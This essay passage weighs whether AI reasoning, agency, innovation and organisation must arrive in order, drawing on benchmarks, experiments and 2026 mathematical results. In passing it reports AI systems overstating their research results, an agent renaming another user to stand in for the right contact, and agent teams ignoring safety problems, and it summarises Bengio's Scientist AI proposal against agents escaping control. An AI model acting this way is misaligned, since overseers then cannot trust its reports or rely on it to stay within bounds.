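In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper, Chai and Railton (2025) count the larva of a sponge as a limited sort of agent. The larva has only a precursor to a nervous system, but it can swim towards light, avoid immediate threats and find a suitable place to settle on a coral reef. They also count a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room by wandering around it and switches itself on when the floor gets dusty. Both use information about their surroundings to achieve something, unlike a grain of sand in a current.

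Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
- having goals
- estimating how well each possible action would serve those goals
- choosing an action and starting it
- planning a series of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning when results differ from what it expected
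- doing all this without outside control

The larva has several of these capacities but can't plan. Logical reasoning isn't on the list. Chai and Railton treat it as an additional capacity of more sophisticated agents, along with memory of past events and communication with others. But they consider reasoning and planning fundamental for those agents.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, once proposed a loose ranking of agents by how they choose what to do, which helps show where reasoning comes in.

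| Grade | How the agent chooses | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does what worked for its ancestors | A newly hatched turtle heads for the sea |
| 2 | Does what has worked for it before | A rat presses the lever that gave it food |
| 3 | Copies what worked for others like it | A young chimpanzee cracks nuts as its mother does |
| 4 | Imagines several plans and picks the best | A hiker compares two routes on a map |
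| 5 | Learns from experience how to think | A chess player learns which positions deserve more time |
| 6 | Copies or works out better ways of thinking | A student adopts a method of weighing costs from a book |

Each grade requires more computation than the last and handles a wider range of situations. People move between the grades all day, because routine tasks such as brushing their teeth don't require comparing alternative plans. An agent can get halfway up the ranking without reasoning, because the first three grades don't require solving a problem through intermediate steps.

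Programs that learn Atari games by trial and error, guided only by the score, belong at grade 2. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, belongs higher because it looks ahead at possible moves. Looking ahead is arguably a kind of reasoning, though it doesn't use words.

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) made the bolder claim that people had built language models that could act successfully without being intelligent. In early 2023 ChatGPT could summarise *The Divine Comedy* better than a mediocre student, yet it couldn't correctly name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Unlike a sea wave, which also changes things but can't learn to do better next time, ChatGPT had improved its replies through reinforcement learning. Floridi has kept to this view. The notice for a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence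 is Not Intelligent*, describes AI systems as solving problems without "genuine reasoning".

*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* denies Floridi's claim that language models lack intelligence. It also doubts his claim that they are agents, because it uses "agent" only for something that things can be "up to".

Floridi's view also has less bearing on OpenAI's levels than it seems to, because he means reasoning that involves understanding, while level 2 only requires solving hard problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model helped to prove in 2026 that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the earlier bound of 240. Astra can solve unfamiliar problems through intermediate steps, whether or not it understands them, so an agent that runs on it is not an example of agency without reasoning in the level 2 sense.

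The highest grades of agency can also depend on reasoning by definition. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) assesses a system's goal-directedness, autonomy, ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. A system that can't reason is bound to do badly on the last two, so on this account it can't reach the highest grades.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

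For general-purpose agents, the best early test comes from October 2024, when Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few weeks after OpenAI's preview of o1. The new Sonnet was not a reasoning model, but it could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing (Anthropic, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Some companies were already trying it on tasks with dozens or even hundreds of steps. It still had trouble with scrolling and dragging, and it scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, though the next-best system scored 7.8%.

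*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares Claude with the full version of o1. It gives scores for SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real bugs in open-source software, and for the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Software repair | Mathematics competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 50.8% | 16.0% |
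| GPT-4o | No | 38.8% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 42.0% | 39.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 48.9% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 49.2% | 79.8% |

o1 scored five times as high as Claude in the competition but slightly lower at repairing software. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, according to Digital Applied (2026), so the gap of 1.9 points is only about ten tasks. Anthropic's own figure for Claude was 49.0%, which would make it a tie. Even a tie is hard to explain if skill at acting simply follows from skill at reasoning. DeepSeek's two models share a pretrained base, and they suggest the same thing. R1 doubled V3's score in mathematics but gained only seven points at software repair.

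Claude's score was partly due to the software around it. In an account of the agent, Anthropic explains that when Claude tried to replace a piece of code, the editing tool checked that the text to be replaced appeared exactly once in the file. If it didn't, the tool returned an error message so that Claude could try again.

A model can also reason without special training in reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best agents of 2024, had no such training and solved only about one in six of the competition mathematics problems. But it still needed some reasoning, because it had to work out what was wrong with each program before it could fix it. Fixing a single fault is also a much smaller task than working independently for several days.

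A later comparison gave more mixed results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with its extended thinking mode on and off. Thinking doubled the model's score on the same mathematics competition, from 30% to 60%. On GAIA, a test in which assistants look things up and use tools, it raised the score only from 56.4% to 60.0%. But DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 50.3% on GAIA, compared with 20.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

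Perhaps Claude had already learned to use tools well, which left less for thinking to improve. DeepSeek's two models also differed in ways other than reasoning. And Claude has still been trained to reason even when its thinking is switched off, so it may have kept some of the benefit.

### The leading models in late 2026

Nobody can repeat the 2024 comparison with today's best models, because all of them are reasoning models. But we can still use their scores to check whether the best reasoner is also the best agent. OpenAI published these figures in September 2026. Terminal-Bench tests how well a model works by typing commands into a computer, and Agents' Last Exam consists of multi-step professional assignments.

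| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agents' Last Exam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 57.9% | 59.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 55.8% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 52.6% | 55.5% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest on every test. The order of the other models depended on the test. Claude Opus 5 was the weakest at mathematics but beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the two agent tests. The rank correlation between mathematics and Terminal-Bench is about 0.6, although five models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

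The extreme imbalance of 2024 has gone. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored under 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026, but Fable 5 reached 88% a few months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering, scoring 80.3% against 58.6%.

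By September the two companies had partly swapped places. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's model led by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, but trailed by 31.4% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra then beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

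A small lead in reasoning is therefore a poor guide to which of these models is the better agent. Reasoning may still be important, because all of them may already have as much as most agents need. Similarly, height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professional player is best because nearly all of them are tall.

### Carrying out a plan

Experiments can separate the parts of agency better than product comparisons can. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan for a task and all the knowledge needed to carry it out, so any failure had to be one of execution.

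Each model had to keep a running total. It received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to the total. If the first word is "apple" (12) and the second is "chair" (−5), the total is 12 after the first turn and 7 after the second.

The models had to answer without writing out any steps. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked, so size seems to improve reliability as well as knowledge.

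The model's accuracy per step started close to 100% and fell as the task went on. The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, in which case a 50% chance of getting all 15 steps right would imply about 95.5% accuracy per step. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of the model's earlier answers before asking for the next one.

Even when the record was completely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the length of the conversation. The largest models almost overcame this problem. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. Larger models were no less affected by these errors. The researchers call the effect of the errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely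 way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

Reasoning training removed the effect. Qwen3 models that think before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones, or they may have started afresh each turn, since their thinking didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling ordinary models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

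The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out steps, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

This is strong evidence that reasoning training helps agents, even when the training uses primary-school arithmetic. Agents may therefore depend on the method that produced reasoners without having to reach the level of problem-solving that OpenAI used to define reasoners.

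But a model that can add up numbers for a long time isn't necessarily a good agent. GPT-5 managed five times as many steps as Claude Sonnet 4, yet Claude was relatively stronger on the agentic tasks in Epoch AI's analysis. A real agent could also write a short program to add the numbers. Sinha and colleagues reply that much of an agent's work is too fuzzy to hand over to a program, and that calling the right tools also requires reliable execution. A model gets no credit under their measure for noticing and correcting a mistake, which a good agent often has to do. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA and a simulated online shop.

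### How acting can improve reasoning

Reasoning may also depend on acting independently. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to the idea that AI would be safer if it only gave answers and left the actions to people. Google Maps works this way. It suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern thinks these "tool" AIs will lose out to agents, which are more useful because most people want to reach their destination rather than just get directions. Gwern also expects agents to be better at reasoning.

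The argument runs as follows:

1. Solving a hard problem involves many choices, such as which part of the input to examine, how long to think, what to look up and which example to study next.
2. Some choices are much better than others. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from a second cat than from another dog.
3. Making such choices and adjusting them in the light of the results is what agents do.
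4. A system that can learn to make these choices well will therefore reason better than one that can't.

AlphaGo, one of Gwern's examples, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game had contained. Similarly, a robot arm would learn very little from a record of random movements, since hardly any of them would end with the arm gripping something. The arm has to try its best guess, see what happens and improve on it.

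Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, which turns it into a tool, so the best agent does as well as the best tool where actions are useless and better where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also compares the best possible system of each kind, so it doesn't show which kind developers will build first. Gwern acknowledges that agents can take far more computation to train, and that reinforcement learning is a very poor way to learn something complex from scratch.

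How much the argument matters for level 3 depends on what counts as an action. Many of Gwern's examples involve attention, which lets a model give some parts of its input more weight than others but operates entirely inside the model. If attention counts as agency, every chatbot was an agent from the start. Looking things up and running experiments are better examples because they bring in new information from outside the model.

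Chai and Railton reach a similar conclusion. They regard every action as a kind of experiment, because its result can contradict what the agent expected. One critic of Gwern's essay replies that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed dataset, and that agents mostly apply it. Reasoning models give both sides some support, since producing them took both pretraining and trial and error.

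If reasoning and agency each improve the other, they can develop in alternating steps, as agents and innovators might.

### Weak, reliable and week-long agents

An agent can act towards a goal without reasoning if its surroundings are simple, as programs that play Atari games and robot vacuum cleaners do. An agent that follows instructions in ordinary language and finds its way around unfamiliar websites needs broad knowledge and some everyday reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had enough of both in 2024, although it wasn't a reasoning model.

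In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, reasoning training improved reliability on long, routine jobs the most. Using larger models and shortening the history also helped, and tools can take over some of the steps. A reliable agent for routine work may therefore need reasoning training only where these other remedies fall short.

Working for a week also requires memory. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and earlier models summarised their work when they ran out of room. Each summary could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI instead lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier work.

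The most impressive example of sustained work so far is an Anthropic experiment described by Hindustan Times. An engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that runs on a laptop. This meets Bloomberg's description of level 3, at least for software, where agents can test their own work.

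One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a messier task, starting a business. A blogger told Fable 5.2 to launch one that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells sales representatives about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. He judged the model "almost" an AGI, though still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The example also covers only setting up a business, which is easier than running one for a year.

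Fable 5.2 is a reasoning model, and there seems to be no comparable example from a model without reasoning training. This fits the view that week-long agents depend on reasoning. But developers now give all their best models that training, so the first successful week-long agents would probably have had it even if it wasn't necessary.

An agent also needs more than skill at hard problems to act independently. thezvi's November 2026 blog review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. That is a serious weakness in an agent that works alone for a week.

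## Does innovation need agency, and do organisations need innovation?

A model that solves extremely hard problems but misjudges what its user wants may be better at innovating than at acting as an agent. If so, AI could reach at least part of level 4 before level 3, as Yang suggested. AI systems were making discoveries well before anyone could trust one with a week of office work, and some of those systems took almost no actions.

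### Discoveries that took little agency

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. The system looks up related proteins, because positions that changed together during evolution probably touch when the protein folds. A neural network uses this information to place the atoms, and also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. By 2022 Google DeepMind had released predictions for over 200 million proteins, while biologists had worked out roughly 200,000 structures by experiment.

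AlphaFold doesn't choose which protein to study or act on the answer. Perhaps it is less an innovator than a very good instrument, since people did the inventive work of designing it. But its predictions are new to people, and biologists use them to develop drugs, so AlphaFold at least fits the wording in OpenAI's document, "AI that can aid in invention".

Defenders of the ladder can set AlphaFold aside as a specialist system more easily than FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built around a general language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of its problems resembles the card game Set, in which each card has four features with three possible values each. Players look for three cards that are all the same or all different on each feature. Mathematicians want to know the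 most cards you can lay out without including such a trio. With four features, the answer is 20. With eight, the largest known layout had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

It worked by repeating a simple loop:

1. People write a program that builds a layout card by card, but leave out the function that decides which card to try next.
2. The language model sees a couple of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one.
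3. A fixed evaluator runs the program, rejects illegal layouts and counts the cards.
4. The best functions go into a database, from which the next round draws.

AlphaEvolve uses the same idea but can rewrite whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

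*AlphaEvolve* describes the system as a coding agent, and the loop tries things and responds to the results. But its only action is submitting a program, and people choose the problem and write the evaluator. It couldn't book a restaurant table or spend several days working for a user. If the 48-multiplication method counts as an invention, AI reached level 4 in 2025 with very little of the agency OpenAI called level 3.

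### Bengio's plan for a scientist that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, proposes "Scientist AI" with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They propose it because they think highly capable agents could escape human control.

Scientist AI would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each theory is. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

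P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose the system has two theories of a disease. The first has a probability of 80% and implies that a new drug will help 90% of the time. The second has a probability of 20% and implies that the drug will help 10% of the time. The system would calculate the chance that the drug helps as 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. It could also identify a trial of this drug as informative, because the theories predict such different results, but it would not run the trial.

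One objection is that science needs experiments, which are actions, and thinking harder can't always replace them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the 3rd century BC that the Earth orbits the Sun. His critics replied that the stars should then seem to shift during the year. They were right, but the shift is so small that astronomers didn't measure it until 1838.

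The objection shows that somebody has to act, but it needn't be the AI. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory work by biologists, who grew crystals and fired X-rays at them. Scientist AI would also depend on people to do experiments, and their pace would limit it. That limit might be acceptable for the sake of safety. But a company that lets its AI order and run experiments would probably learn faster, which is why Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools. Bengio's plan therefore offers a way to have innovation without AI agency, but companies may not choose it.

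### How the proofs of 2026 came about

The mathematical results of 2026 are far more impressive than AlphaEvolve's, but they are weaker evidence that innovation is possible without agency, because agents produced several of them.

In August, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of an AI agent producing a new mathematical result. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function that matter for the primes lie on a single line. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. After the employee told it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros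 are on the line, up from 41.6%, but didn't prove the hypothesis itself. The employee mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going".

OpenAI used many more agents for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can, only a week after the company started work. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and communicate with others in their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous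 but adds that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them.

A person played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November after working with Claude for about six weeks. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real one, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. So Claude made a large part of the discovery, but with a person's guidance.

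Other results reveal less about agency:

- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It implies that there is no efficient way to calculate the permanent of a matrix, although the formula differs from that of the easily calculated determinant only in its plus and minus signs. Anthropic credited the discovery to an internal research model, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports.
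- A day later OpenAI published a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to the power of 2.25, and that no method can do better in the long run. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the question as open since 1969. AlphaEvolve had saved a single multiplication in one small case.
- On 4 December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and related questions. The main paper disproves the conjecture by constructing shapes that can be stretched into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but never smoothly. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) reports that the papers bear the name of an unreleased internal model.

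A model named as the discoverer found the argument, but it may have worked alone for a week or answered a long series of questions from a mathematician.

These systems clearly met the stronger version of level 4, in which AI comes up with innovations of its own. Their ideas varied in originality. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. He said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with these ideas but never put them together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. But even a new combination of old ideas is a discovery if it settles a question that nobody could answer before.

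### Open-ended research and office work

By the autumn of 2026, AI could settle questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, but its performance in office work was much less consistent. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

In Hong's November study, none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand, which can reveal faults that an automatic test would miss. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the staff standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they are about level on Epoch's benchmark index. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

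Not all of the weaknesses Hong found are failures of agency. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. An employee with these faults would struggle both to innovate and to work unsupervised.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested invention more directly. Two models had to develop an AI training method that worked as well as a recent one by human researchers, without having seen the human method. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

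AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. In this case AI could act as an agent but innovated poorly, which fits the order that OpenAI's list implies.

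The apparent order of agents and innovators depends on which kinds of work we compare. Innovators came before reliable agents if we compare mathematical discovery with office work, but agents came first within AI research. In mathematics the two arrived close together, because the systems that made some of the discoveries also worked for a day or more with little supervision.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, either. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes and used a model it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, whereas Epoch tested public models on much smaller budgets. Companies also choose which discoveries to announce. OpenAI tried its new model on all the remaining Millennium Prize problems and other important ones, and announced the one it solved. Success is also judged differently in the two kinds of work, since a single theorem can make a mathematician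 famous but an office worker's reputation depends on average performance.

### One success or no failures

That difference may explain a good deal. Suppose an AI has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and a computer can recognise a correct proof. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Now suppose another AI has to pay 3,000 invoices and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. Its chance of making no mistakes is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even with that success rate, it can leave errors in the accounts, whereas an AI can be an excellent innovator even if nearly all its attempts fail.

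The calculation exaggerates the value of repetition, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis are an example. The checker also has to be very strict. If it wrongly accepted 1 bad proof in 1,000, 3,000 attempts would produce about three correct proofs and three false ones, and there would be no way to tell which were correct.

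Lean, the programming language these companies use to write their formal proofs, is strict enough. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean long, and volunteers had verified it by the next day.

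Checkable answers also help in training, since reinforcement learning depends on identifying which attempts succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued after the Riemann proof that its methods should make AI very good at anything you can definitely test. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the opposite possibility, that such skill doesn't spread far beyond mathematics and programming. In that case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can't check a wedding plan, and it isn't practical to hold thousands of weddings to find out which plan works.

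AI does better where tests are quick, so being able to test an answer isn't enough. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works, yet Epoch's models achieved very little. Each test of a training method requires an experiment, so a few thousand dollars buys far fewer attempts than it would in pure mathematics. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of a program used in AlphaFold. In January 2026, an AI system produced a version of this program that was over 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts thought it used a similar strategy to the best human programmers but executed it better. The same essay contrasts this with Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, which cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%.

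The evidence suggests that innovation doesn't strictly depend on agency, and that a system can make discoveries without first becoming reliable at office work. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made discoveries with a fixed loop, and Bengio's design would leave all the acting to people. Agency still helps a lot when a problem needs many attempts, as the Navier–Stokes and zeta results suggest. When progress requires physical experiments, an AI that can't carry them out will depend on those who can.

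### AI systems that run businesses

AI might be able to run an organisation without innovating, just as it might be able to innovate without being a good employee. Manheim's examples of shops and taxi companies show that people can run organisations without innovating, so evidence of what goes wrong when AI does such work is more useful.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and human resources, set in a simulated software company. Agents could use the company's websites and files, and chat with colleagues played by language models. The best agent at first completed 24% of the tasks, and a newer model later raised this to 30%. Those scores are now old, but the agents also made instructive mistakes, which had little to do with a lack of new ideas. One agent learned which colleague it should speak to next and then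 stopped without contacting her. Another couldn't find the right person on the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. Agents also did worse at administrative and financial tasks than at programming, even though most people would find programming harder.

A real shop produced similar problems. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, looked for suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It was reasonably enterprising, and quickly found suppliers when a customer asked for a particular Dutch chocolate milk. But the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some of them to pay into an account that didn't exist. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a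 soft drink that Claude could have bought for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic and Andon Labs later gave the shop newer models, better records of its stock and customers, and a second AI to act as chief executive. Business improved considerably. The most useful change was making Claude check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it had the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper it was supposed to restrain.

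By late 2026 people were delegating more serious work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) mentions Mithril Medicine, a start-up developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. Its founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. He used Claude to organise contracts, deliveries and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and to handle other parts of the business. In under 18 months one treatment went from an idea to promising results in mice, and Anthropic then bought the company.

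Mithril shows that AI can take over much of the coordination that a company normally hires staff to do. But Tranbarger was there to notice when something had gone wrong, and the outside laboratories had their own employees. Mithril was a very small organisation with an AI at its centre, but the AI did not do the organisation's work by itself. The business that Fable 5.2 set up for a blogger also had a human owner.

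### Coordinating many agents

An AI that did all the work of a large organisation would probably consist of many agents, as Pachocki's planned research lab would. A group can do more than a single agent, but it can also go wrong in ways a single agent can't.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues used software and consulting tasks to investigate why teams of agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes somebody else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

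Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain fault 90% of the time, so it misses the fault 10% of the time. In a team of five, each agent checks only 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody checks is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the team misses the fault more often than the single agent does.

Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably solve the problem. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Both are ordinary management techniques, which suggests that organisational performance depends partly on how people arrange the agents, and that a more inventive model wouldn't necessarily make a better team.

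Anthropic had a similar experience when it set Claude to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, so that agents can see what remains to be done and work on separate parts at once. Dozens of them finished the proof in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher.

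This is probably the best machine example of organisation-scale work without innovation. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code. At the public price of a comparable model, their output would have cost about $300,000. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had £1 million and five years to lead a human team doing the same job. Yet The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes him as saying that the result faithfully follows the early literature and "adds nothing". He was still very impressed, because the project's value lay in getting an enormous amount of known mathematics exactly right.

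This organisation was unusually easy to run, however, because every agent shared one fixed goal and Lean caught any false step. In a company, the sales department may promise something the engineers can't build, and no program will catch the mistake.

Some businesses, such as drug companies, need innovation in the long run because competitors will eventually overtake them if they never change. But many others do well by adopting what someone else has invented. The owner of a fast-food franchise has to hire staff, keep the kitchen clean and order the right number of buns, while head office designs the menu. An AI could do the owner's work without inventing anything, provided it can act independently for long periods and stop its agents from relying on one another to do the checks.

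## Does human skill development show an order that AI would follow?

OpenAI's list resembles the course of a person's life. A child learns to talk, then to solve problems at school, then to live and work without supervision, and some adults go on to invent things or lead organisations. If people acquire these abilities in that order, perhaps AI has to as well.

A July 2026 Insight Note from ShanghaiTech University makes the comparison explicit, with a sixth layer on top.

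| What AI learns | How | Human counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Knowledge | Pretraining on text from the internet | Reading ten thousand books |
| 2. Thinking | Reinforcement learning on hard maths and logic | Thinking ten thousand steps deep |
| 3. Agency | Long tasks with tools, in real or simulated settings | Travelling ten thousand miles |
| 4. Innovation | Scientific discovery from first principles | Learning without end |
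| 5. Organisation | Coordination among many agents | Working as a group |
| 6. Culture | Passing on values and education | The development of civilisation |

The note calls this progression rigorous but gives no evidence for the order. The traditional Chinese saying "Read ten thousand books, travel ten thousand miles" recommends both reading and travel, but doesn't require finishing the reading first.

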